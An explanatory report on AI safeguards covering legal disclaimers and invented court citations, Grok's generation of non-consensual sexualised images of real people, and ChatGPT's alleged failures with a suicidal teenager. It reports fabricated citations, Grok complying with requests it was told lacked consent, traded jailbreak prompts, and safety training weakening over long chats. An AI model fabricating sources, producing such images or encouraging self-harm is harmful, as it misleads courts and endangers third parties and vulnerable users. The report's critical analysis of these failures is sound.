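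Warnings from a judge don't always work either. In *Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue*, a lawyer kept filing false citations after several warnings, even in his reply to an order asking him to explain earlier ones. The judge ended the case by ruling against his client, according to The National Law Review's *Don't Let Your Lawyer's AI Problem Become Yours*. Inexperience in the law doesn't seem to be the main cause of such filings. The same article describes a federal prosecutor with thirty years' experience who resigned in March 2026 over a brief with invented quotations, and a solo practitioner with forty years' experience who was writing in a hurry over a weekend.

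Judges wrote about these cases because they are some of the worst. Lawyers who read the disclaimer, look up every citation and delete the fake ones don't appear in court orders.

### What the Charlotin database counts

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases when he updated it on 10 October 2026, and 1,492 came from the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal-technology vendor that downloaded the file two days later. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases worldwide involve people representing themselves. They often have no lawyer to ask and may not know how to look up a case. But many cases involve lawyers too. Vaquill counted 14 such US decisions in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by early October.

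Charlotin's database normally includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI. He excludes bare accusations, but makes exceptions for some decisions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. Fake citations are the most typical entry, but the database also covers other invented arguments and evidence. A New Mexico murder appeal is a likely candidate for inclusion. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, ChatGPT made up police testimony and the state's highest court fined the lawyer for it.

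The database omits errors that nobody caught and those that a judge noticed but didn't comment on. It also relies on people sending in cases, so most of its cases may be American partly because more people are looking for them in the United States.

A bigger limitation is that nobody knows how many court papers lawyers and litigants wrote with AI, so the database gives no error rate. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If many more people use chatbots for legal work, the number of bad filings can rise even while each user becomes more careful. Without an error rate, the database can't show whether disclaimers work, because two thousand failures could occur whether most users obey a warning or nobody reads it.

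It's also hard to read a trend from the running total. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put it at 712 at the end of December 2025. It reached 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October, growing by about five cases a day in both periods. Yet *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports new research in which the number of court cases with AI errors fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true, because the database also gains older decisions as people find them. For the same reason, counts for recent quarters can be too low at first. If the fall is real, fines and publicity are plausible causes, but the on-screen notice is not, since it was also there while the numbers were rising.

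Better models may not solve the problem soon. Researchers at Princeton gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 of the resulting citations. They report in Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1, since superseded, invented 6.57% of its citations, a statistically significant step backwards. If each citation had an independent 6.57% chance of being fake, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one fake about 74% of the time. In practice, the errors probably cluster in obscure areas of law, so some briefs would have several and others none.

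Specialist legal products search a library of real documents before they answer, which reduces hallucinations but doesn't eliminate them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites an article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. These figures and Princeton's come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the products. Lawyers who pay for a specialist tool still need to check its answers.

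### Experiments with and without a warning

Court records contain no comparison group, but in an experiment a researcher can show a warning to some people and not to others, then compare how they behave. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review 18 studies of how people use AI answers that may be wrong. They ask separately whether a user suspects that an answer may be wrong, whether she checks it, and whether she relies on it. The Louisiana lawyer knew that his draft contained errors, didn't check the new version and relied on it. Most of the studies measure only reliance, so it is hard to tell at which point a warning failed.

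The most direct test used ChatGPT's own notice. In *"ChatGPT can make mistakes" warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) randomly assigned medical students working on diagnoses with ChatGPT to see the notice or not. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice didn't change how far the students followed the chatbot's advice. Medical students have had some training in doubting a diagnosis, so it seems a reminder might have worked on them. But this is one trial with one kind of task, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none.

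Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To rely or not to rely?*, compared a disclaimer with two alternatives. They recruited 400 people online and gave them logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, or asked them to estimate a number from a picture. Everyone received advice from a language model, some of it wrong. One group saw a disclaimer that stayed on the screen. Another saw advice with words highlighted where the model's uncertainty was highest. A third group got advice that implied the answer but left them to work it out.

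All three designs reduced over-reliance (following the model when it is wrong) in at least some versions of the task. They generally did not improve appropriate reliance (following good advice and rejecting bad). In some groups, people became more confident after choosing poorly whether to trust the model. Blanchard and colleagues consider this the most direct evidence so far that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

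A safeguard that reduces trust in every answer can lower over-reliance and still leave the user with fewer correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, while a user working alone gets half right. If she accepts everything, she has 80 correct answers. Now suppose a warning makes her reject 20 answers at random, 16 right and 4 wrong, and answer those questions herself. Her over-reliance falls, because she accepts 16 wrong answers instead of 20. But she ends up with about 74 correct answers, 64 from the model and about 10 of her own. If she instead rejected 15 wrong answers and 5 right ones, she would have about 85.

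People can also accept a general warning about a source and still believe specific claims from it. Spearing and colleagues (2025) tested ways to counter misinformation written by AI, including discrediting AI as a source before people read the text. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this made people more sceptical of AI but didn't significantly reduce the influence of the specific false claims on their reasoning. So if users tell a provider in a survey that they know its chatbot makes mistakes, that is poor evidence that they will spot one.

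*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), an exploratory study by a high-school student, argues that AI disclaimers can create overconfidence. It is the newest of these experiments and has the weakest data. Todkar asked 52 people, mostly young and highly educated, to rate about ten short paragraphs each on finance, medicine or AI, and collected 378 sets of ratings. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had a small one at the end, a bold one at the end or a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the paragraph, how likely it was to be correct and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

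Average trust was high, at 3.94. The position of the disclaimer made no statistically significant difference to its reported influence. Influence was rated highest for bold text, at 3.40, compared with 3.12 among people who saw no disclaimer. That gap of 0.28 points is about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings spread). People who saw no disclaimer could not have been influenced by one, so the question was probably a poor measure of what disclaimers do.

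The overconfidence claim goes beyond the data. Todkar's results section compares trust between subjects, and between paragraphs with and without persuasive phrases such as "experts recommend", but not between paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. Participants didn't have to make a decision. The disclaimer on the AI paragraphs called them general information about AI systems, which doesn't tell readers that a machine wrote the text. The study is consistent with disclaimers having little effect, but a larger one could easily find a modest effect in either direction.

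### Why a warning might not work

Perhaps people don't notice the warning. Laughery and Wogalter's account of product warnings treats noticing as the first step, and a failure there would fit Nield's story. But almost none of the evidence on AI disclaimers tests this. Todkar didn't measure whether participants had read the disclaimer, and proposes eye-tracking and reading times for future work. Bo, Wan and Anderson kept their disclaimer on the screen throughout, but it didn't improve judgement, so visibility alone doesn't seem to be enough.

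Habituation is a related and plausible idea. A person who sees the same sentence under every answer, whether about a recipe or a lawsuit, may stop taking it in. Todkar reports signs of this in his AI paragraphs, where the top banner had the lowest reported influence, at 3.11. But paragraphs with no disclaimer scored 3.12, and a gap of 0.01 between groups of about 40 ratings is noise. Each participant also saw only about ten paragraphs in one sitting. To test habituation, researchers would have to follow the same users for weeks and see whether they check answers less as the notice becomes familiar.

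Todkar's more interesting suggestion is that people read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty. One participant wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. People sometimes trust a salesman more after he admits a small fault. But the support for this suggestion comes from open-ended comments, and Blanchard and colleagues say that nobody has studied whether users see a chatbot's disclaimers as credible or manipulative. The suggestion may well be true of some users, but there is no good estimate of how many.

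The effort of checking an answer is the best supported of the four explanations. In *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) report a large preregistered experiment (one with the analysis planned in advance) on question answering. People relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources, and more on both right and wrong answers when the model gave an explanation without sources. Blanchard and colleagues interpret this to mean that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation makes it feel complete without making it easier to check. They acknowledge in their review that few studies observe the steps between seeing a cue and relying on the answer.

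The legal cases partly fit this explanation. The *Mata* lawyers had poor access to the cases they needed, and The Straits Times reports that Charlotin's data suggest time pressure makes the problem worse. The Princeton researchers add that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones, which can take longer to verify. But checking one citation usually takes a few minutes in a free database, and a fine costs far more than that time is worth. Lawyers may be weighing a certain loss of time now against a small chance of getting caught, or they may not think to check an answer that looks finished. AI tools save lawyers time mainly by producing finished-looking text, and checking it as a disclaimer advises uses up some of that time.

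Companies also weaken their own warnings by advertising. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the organisation that posts a disclaimer usually promotes the same system as reliable. The US Federal Trade Commission penalised DoNotPay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence. A user who sees both a prominent advertisement and a small-print disclaimer could reasonably assume that the company means the advertisement, but no experiment in the review measures how much advertising offsets a disclaimer.

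### Warnings that did better

The most promising design is to tell people where a system tends to fail. In *Improving human-AI collaboration with descriptions of AI behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people short descriptions of the kinds of case an AI system handled badly. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this helped people find errors and rely on the system more appropriately across three tasks, so it seems to have improved their judgement as well as their caution. A user who knows which answers to suspect can reject those and keep the rest, like the user who finished with 85 correct answers in the example above.

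A warning of this kind might tell lawyers that the chatbot often attributes invented quotations to real decisions, and that they should search for each quotation in the full text. That is more useful than telling them it can make mistakes. The warning would need regular updating. A notice written after *Mata* would have told lawyers to check that each case exists, and Hersh's cases would have passed that check. The provider also has to know where its model fails. In a paper on detecting hallucinations, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) found that invented answers cluster around the limits of a model's knowledge, so a provider could in principle show a warning only on the answers that need one.

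A system can also report that it has no information. Kaate and colleagues (2025) had people question AI-generated personas, fictional customers used in product research, and included questions that the data behind the personas couldn't answer. Blanchard and colleagues count a plain statement that no data exist as one of the cues that do change behaviour, but they doubt that a company's chatbot would often give one. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that when a model's explanations matched its internal confidence, people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Both designs give users new information about the particular answer they are reading, which a fixed disclaimer can't do.

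Citing sources helps less in law than in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because the chatbot often invents the source. A false citation looks as authoritative as a real one to a reader who doesn't follow it. A citation helps only if it links to the decision, so that a missing page shows the citation is fake. Free tools can do some of this checking. Hicks describes tools from the Free Law Project, a US non-profit, that check AI output against real court records, and Charlotin has built a reference checker.

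A legal product could look up every citation before showing the answer and hold back those it can't find. The warning would then become a guard that doesn't rely on the lawyer's memory. A court could run the same check on each filing. A simple look-up would have caught the fake cases in *Mata* but none of Hersh's quotations. Checking quotations requires searching the decision's text, and even that won't detect a real quotation cited for a claim it doesn't support. Courts can also require people to check citations. UNC Law Library mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules under which filings must include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

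There are still reasons to use a plain disclaimer. It costs almost nothing, and it reduced over-reliance in parts of Bo, Wan and Anderson's experiment. Even an effect of one or two percentage points, which a trial of ordinary size could easily miss, could prevent many errors in a product with millions of users. People in online experiments also have little at stake, and someone about to file a lawsuit might take the notice more seriously, although the Louisiana lawyer evidently didn't. Whether a disclaimer also protects the company that posts it is a separate legal question.

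However, a general warning could do some harm if it makes people ignore good answers, which they already often miss. In a randomised study, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 members of the public to work out what was wrong with a patient in one of ten medical scenarios. The language models identified a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when tested alone, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their ordinary resources. The researchers attribute the gap to the interaction between people and models. They didn't test a disclaimer, but making people more distrustful in general would probably not have closed a gap of 60 percentage points.

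On this evidence, a provider should keep its disclaimer but expect it to help very little. A more useful warning would name the errors the model actually makes and appear beside the answers most likely to contain them, with a link or tool that lets the user check in seconds. When software can easily detect an error, such as a citation to a court case that doesn't exist, the provider has little excuse for leaving the user to catch it.

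## Grok's limits on editing photographs of real people

ChatGPT's disclaimer is shown to the lawyer who will have to pay the fine. But when someone asks an image model to undress a person in a photograph, the user already knows what he is asking for, and the person in the photograph never sees a disclaimer. A warning can't protect her, so she depends on the request being blocked. In early 2026, blocking such requests to Grok was up to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which made the chatbot and owned the social network X. (SpaceX has since bought xAI, which is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence.) OpenAI could point to a hospital supplier or a toy maker that had ignored its rules, but xAI was both provider and deployer, and it also owned the site where the pictures spread.

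Users could reach Grok's image tools in several ways. On X, they could write a public post to Grok's account, which would reply with the picture. Just before Christmas 2025, xAI added an "edit image" button that let users alter any picture on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*. Users could also make pictures privately in Grok's app and on its website. One company controlled all of these, but it didn't restrict them at the same time or in the same way.

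From late December, users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, according to the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

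### How researchers counted the images

Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, all from the first week of January. One model identified pictures of women, and the other classified pictures as sexual or not. The reporters then checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41% of the full set, or about 1.8 million images, were sexualised pictures of women.

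The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that researches online abuse, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January and classed about 65% as sexualised. That share implies a total of just over 3 million sexualised images over the period. The group's figure is higher partly because it counted men and children as well as women, and because it used a broad definition that included anyone in underwear or swimwear.

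The group found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated from these that Grok had made more than 23,000. Even if the group classified every picture correctly, sampling error means the true number could plausibly range from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the result as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This slightly overstates the finding, because the figure is an estimate, not a minimum, and a picture of a child in swimwear may not meet the legal definition of abuse material.

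The research group AI Forensics studied a slightly earlier period, 25 December to 1 January. It collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the material it examined, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. About 81% of those people presented as women. Google's Gemini model estimated ages and classified 2% of the images as showing someone aged 18 or younger, a category that includes some adults.

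These estimates don't show how many people had agreed to the pictures. Musk's bikini picture of himself, for example, would count as sexualised under the Center's definition. But many users were clearly altering photographs of strangers, and some of the women pictured complained on X, so the share of pictures made without consent was probably large.

### Subscribers only

On 8 January X limited Grok's image creation to users who paid for certain premium features. This account check didn't change which images those users could request. The number of images fell significantly, according to Conger and colleagues, presumably because most users weren't paying. A subscription also gives the company payment details that it can pass to the police, which may deter some people.

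A subscriber could still get the same picture. Virginia's attorney general later argued that the change "simply made that generation profitable" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). The limit also didn't cover Grok's separate app and website. It is less clear what happened to the edit button, because KPBS's *California investigates Elon Musk’s AI company after ‘avalanche’ of complaints* (2026) describes a limit on image editing in general, while Conger and colleagues describe one on image creation and don't mention the button.

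### The ban on revealing clothing

On 14 January X said that nobody, subscriber or not, could now prompt Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that X blocked altered photographs of this kind worldwide, which should have covered the edit button as well as the public replies. X blocked pictures that Grok generated from scratch only in places where they are illegal, which it didn't name.

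Blocking by country doesn't reliably protect the person in the picture, because the block depends on where the user is. A woman in a country that bans such pictures isn't protected if the user is in a country that allows them.

The public replies did improve. Conger and colleagues found that after the change Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Someone who asks for a leotard is using a gap in the rule more than defeating a filter, though the difference probably matters little to the woman pictured. Repairs can easily leave such gaps, because engineers start with the requests that caused complaints and users move on to similar ones. In June 2026 the BBC reported that testers had got past ChatGPT's image filter again after OpenAI repaired it.

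The private chatbot was a much bigger gap. On 16 January, two days after the new rule, Reuters found that Grok still made such pictures privately on request, according to Free Malaysia Today's *California demands Elon Musk’s xAI stop producing sexual deepfake content* (2026).

Reuters then published the results of a fuller test, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters in the US and the UK gave Grok fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other and asked it to show them in sexual or humiliating poses. They made up stories in which the people pictured were friends, colleagues or strangers who hadn't consented. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced the pictures for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had also warned that the person was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to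 degrade the person.

The reporters tried again on 27 and 28 January, after asking xAI for comment. Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts, or 67%, down from 82% in the first round. With so few prompts, the difference could be due to chance. xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies" and didn't say whether it had changed anything between the two rounds.

Grok described the request as inappropriate in only seven of the cases where it didn't comply. In others it gave no response or a generic error, or made a picture of somebody else. The errors may have stopped pictures by chance rather than because of a safeguard, so the share of prompts that Grok identified as harmful could be much lower than the share that failed to produce the requested picture.

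ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined all the identical or nearly identical prompts that Reuters gave them. The reporters didn't ask any of the systems for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so their test didn't measure how well Grok blocked those. It also didn't measure how often ordinary users made such requests in private. The reporters had told Grok that the person in the photograph hadn't consented, so the common defence of weak filters, that software can't determine whether someone has consented, doesn't apply here.

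The UK regulator's account is hard to reconcile with these results. Ofcom writes in an October 2026 update that xAI restricted the standalone service "at that time", meaning around January, to stop people generating or viewing pictures of real people in revealing attire. But Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the app and website still allowed sexual content, and at least one of the Reuters reporters who got such pictures was in London. xAI may have added the restriction after 28 January, or it may have already been in place but worked badly. Ofcom doesn't give an exact date or any test results.

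California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in a February interview that xAI still allowed some sexualised content for paying subscribers, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. He didn't specify whether this included pictures of real people.

### The British limits of October 2026

Ofcom's October update also describes new limits on standalone Grok. People with UK internet addresses can no longer use its image generator to view, make or share pornography, either in the app or through links. xAI has stopped its companion chatbots, such as Ani, from having sexually explicit conversations with UK users. Ofcom had pressed for these limits to keep pornography away from children.

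The new limits therefore address a different problem from the one in January. A picture of a colleague in a bikini usually isn't pornography, so protection against it still depends on the earlier restriction. The new limits don't apply to users abroad, and a UK user can appear to be abroad by routing their connection through another country. Ofcom says it will monitor how xAI applies the new limits but reports no tests of them, and the journalists' tests from January are too old to show whether the limits work.

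Ofcom found one fault by gathering evidence rather than relying on X's description of its safeguards. In certain circumstances, X was showing age-restricted pornography to users who hadn't proved they were adults. X has since changed its service so that the restriction applies consistently.

### Did users get round a block, or was there none?

xAI has put the responsibility on users. In January Musk warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content", as quoted in ANI's *California Attorney General launches probe into Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). In November the company said that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It also said that it takes action against the accounts of people who try to break its safeguards, and notifies the police.

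Users bear some responsibility, since they chose the photographs and typed the requests, and those in Britain can face prosecution for creating such pictures. A determined person could also run an image model on their own computer, outside xAI's control. Some users got around blocks. According to Rankin, Virginia alleges that people openly traded jailbreak prompts for Grok and that Musk's companies were slow to respond. Grok typically refused to make nude images, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, so some of the most explicit pictures of real people may have required a bypass.

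But most of the images the researchers counted probably didn't require users to bypass a block. The Center's definition covers pictures of people in swimwear and underwear, and until 14 January Grok would make these for users who simply asked. Aaj TV's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos* describes an early Reuters count of public requests, in which Grok fully complied at least 21 times. The users openly named the clothing they wanted to see. Bypasses probably made up only a small part of the total, but the exact share is unknown because the estimates don't include how every user worded a prompt.

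Users who moved from Grok's public account to its private chatbot in the weeks after the ban also avoided the public account's filter rather than defeating it. xAI either had no such filter on the chatbot or had one that let most of the Reuters prompts through.

Critics say that xAI left the blocks out on purpose. Virginia's lawsuit alleges that the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" and advertised a "spicy mode" meant to produce nudity. According to the lawsuit, Grok's published system prompt, its standing instructions, told it to assume good intentions and stated that words such as "teenage" don't necessarily mean that someone is underage. Vergnolle writes that xAI removed the guardrails or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites reporting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service had an estimated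 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year.

No court has ruled on Virginia's allegations, and the lawsuit relies heavily on press investigations. A small safety team doesn't prove that anyone intended the result. There is much better evidence for the weaker claim that xAI could have blocked these requests. Three rivals refused the Reuters prompts, and in mid-January, two weeks after the surge began, X stopped most bikini requests to its public account. It could probably have done so before adding an edit button in December.

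A strict block would also have stopped legitimate edits by people who want to see themselves in a swimsuit, or by shops that sell swimsuits, because the model can't check who is in the photograph. But this group is small compared with the number of people whom users were undressing without permission, and X evidently accepted this drawback when it banned such edits for everyone.

At this scale, punishing users afterwards is a poor substitute for a block. Grok's account was posting between five and six images a second, and each one was public before a reviewer could look at it. Taking a picture down doesn't remove copies people have already saved.

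xAI might defend looser rules for the private chatbot on the grounds that its pictures don't appear automatically in front of millions of people. This is a reasonable argument for treating public replies as the first priority. It doesn't justify leaving the private chatbot open for weeks, since a user can post a private picture himself or use it for blackmail. KPBS notes that the FBI warned in 2024 of a growing number of people using deepfake tools to extort the young. A provider can avoid the whole problem by checking each picture as the model produces it, before sending it to any interface, and then adding stricter rules for public posts.

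### Where the investigations stand

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026 and had not reached a decision by October. After X fixed its age checks, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and how X handles complaints and reports. It has gathered its evidence and will now decide whether X met its duties to protect people in the UK from illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to think X failed, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

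The case doesn't cover pictures made in the standalone app or on the website, the interfaces that xAI had left most open in January, because of a gap in the UK's Online Safety Act. Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* (2026) says that the Act treats an AI picture shared on a social network like any other post. But it exempts a chatbot if people can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites, and it can't generate pornography. The last condition may explain why Ofcom could press xAI about children seeing pornography on standalone Grok, even though it said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images there.

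The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. According to the Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the case examines whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report first. PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks* notes that opening proceedings doesn't prejudge the outcome. The case was still undecided when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December.

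Vergnolle's research suggests that X will have difficulty making its case, because none of its three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a potential risk, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X had to include it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid assessing an AI tool by calling it a separate service, even when the tool posts its results on the platform.

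California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation in mid-January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General, 2026) cites state laws on child abuse images, non-consensual sexual images and unfair business practices. The letter demanded that xAI stop creating such images and stop helping others create them, and gave the company five days to confirm what it was doing in response. In February Bonta was still seeking confirmation that the conduct had stopped. He said that xAI had deflected responsibility, and that stopping didn't excuse what it had already done.

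Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and an order making the companies give up any profits from the conduct. It argues in part that X misled the public about the January restrictions by announcing that it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing, while the app and website still allowed users to make sexualised pictures of people without their consent. If the court agrees, a company could be liable for describing a block on one interface as though it covered all of them.

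Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Providers can't sell a system capable of this in the EU unless it has "adequate technical safeguards" against it, and the ban also applies to people who use one for this purpose, according to The Journal's *EU ban on AI apps that can generate fake nude images*. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needs new provisions when it could vigorously enforce those it has. But the ban seems to add something, because it applies to an AI system whether or not the system is part of a social network.

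Under the EU's ban on non-consensual AI-generated nudes, a provider that blames its users will still have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's draft guidelines on how the ban applies are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). Useful guidelines would require providers to test every interface to a model, including private ones, and to repeat the tests after each fix.

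## ChatGPT's crisis messages and the Raine lawsuit

Grok's filters had to protect the people in photographs, but when someone tells a chatbot about thoughts of suicide, the safeguard has to protect the user. ChatGPT often responds with a crisis message that gives a helpline number or urges the user to contact someone they trust. The message is a warning, so the user can keep typing after reading it.

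Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by bypassing its safeguards. If a court accepts this defence, a provider could escape liability by warning its users and forbidding the dangerous use in its terms.

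### What the parents allege

In their *Complaint*, Matthew and Maria Raine (2025) say their son started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024, was telling it about his low mood by late autumn, and mentioned suicide in December. They allege that over the following months ChatGPT gave him information about methods, approved of his plans and discouraged him from telling his family. Their *First Amended Complaint*, from autumn 2025, puts his use at under an hour a day in December and nearly four hours a day by March.

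Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI describe the crisis messages differently. In their original complaint, the parents say that ChatGPT "sometimes" added "perfunctory crisis resources" while continuing to answer. In the amended complaint, they say that it often gave no warning, even in a first exchange. OpenAI says in its November 2025 court filing, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), that ChatGPT made more than 100 referrals to help. These accounts are compatible. The parents say that OpenAI's moderation classifiers flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If 100 referrals had each answered a different flagged message, roughly a quarter of those messages would have received one.

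The parents object mainly that the conversations continued after the crisis messages. According to the original complaint, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation with Adam, although the classifiers scored 181 of the flagged messages above 50% for self-harm risk and 23 above 90%. They also missed an image he uploaded on the day he died, scoring it 0%. But if the parents are right, the larger problem is that even a high score didn't lead to any action. The parents argue that OpenAI knew how to build a block, because ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book.

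They also allege that OpenAI had deliberately removed a block. According to the amended complaint, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when it launched in 2022. In May 2024 OpenAI published new instructions for its models, directing ChatGPT to listen sympathetically to users who brought up self-harm and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. The amended complaint gives two dates for the end of the old rule, May 2024 in one place and February 2025 in another. In it, the plaintiffs also acknowledge that the instructions still barred ChatGPT from encouraging or enabling self-harm and allowed it to offer crisis resources.

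No court has tested these allegations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the parents quoted selected parts of the chats, which need more context. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it said the family wanted only some of them to stay sealed.

Returning to outright refusals would not obviously be safer, because a person who confides in a chatbot and gets a one-line refusal may feel rejected and tell nobody else. But OpenAI could have kept ChatGPT talking about Adam's feelings while having it refuse every request for dangerous information. The parents' strongest criticism is that ChatGPT allegedly kept talking with him without reliably refusing those requests. In a September 2025 open letter quoted in the amended complaint, a group of clinicians recommended another option. When a user expresses suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT would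 immediately explain that it isn't human and can't provide the support they need, and direct them to someone they trust or, in the US, to 988, a crisis line anyone can call or text.

### Why safeguards weaken in long conversations

In August 2025 OpenAI said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, which is close to the Raine allegations, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

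Safety training may have less effect late in a long conversation because a model bases each reply on as much of the conversation as it can hold. Early on, that text contains little that could outweigh the training. After several hundred messages, it contains a long record of how the user and the chatbot talk to each other. Models tend to continue the patterns they are given, so a long run of warm, accommodating replies makes another one more likely. Developers have probably also trained and tested their models on far more short conversations than long ones, because long ones take more work to write and grade.

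OpenAI admitted that an update had made GPT-4o, the model Adam used, "overly supportive but disingenuous", a statement his parents quote. A model that tends to agree with users is especially risky for someone who keeps returning to the same hopeless thought.

A classifier that scores each message separately can also miss a risk that builds up over weeks of conversation, such as growing isolation. OpenAI notes that a message may seem harmless on its own even when the wider pattern is worrying.

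A long conversation also gives a safeguard more chances to fail, even if it never weakens, just as repeated bypass attempts do. If each reply independently had a 99.5% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance of at least one unsafe reply in 300 would be about 78%, so a heavy user needs a much more reliable safeguard than an occasional one. The amended complaint says that Adam sent over 300 messages in a single day in his final weeks, but the 78% isn't an estimate for his case because most of those messages presumably weren't about suicide.

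The parents call OpenAI's explanation a distraction. In their amended complaint, they accept that safeguards weaken over time but argue that the real cause was OpenAI's decision to drop the outright refusal. The transcripts could help settle this, since OpenAI's explanation would be more plausible if ChatGPT handled early messages well and later ones badly, whereas dangerous answers from the start would mean the instructions or the training were at fault. Engineers could also ask GPT-4o the same question in a new conversation and at the end of a long one, then compare the answers.

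Neither explanation clears OpenAI of responsibility. Long conversations are a normal way to use a chatbot, and the company encouraged them with a memory feature that carried details from one chat to the next.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI announced safeguards for teenagers and people in crisis a week after the parents sued, though it said the work had already begun, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It introduced parental controls that September. It also widened access to crisis hotlines, added break reminders during long sessions, and began routing sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. Routing is promising because it changes which model answers and, unlike a crisis message, doesn't rely on a distressed person to act.

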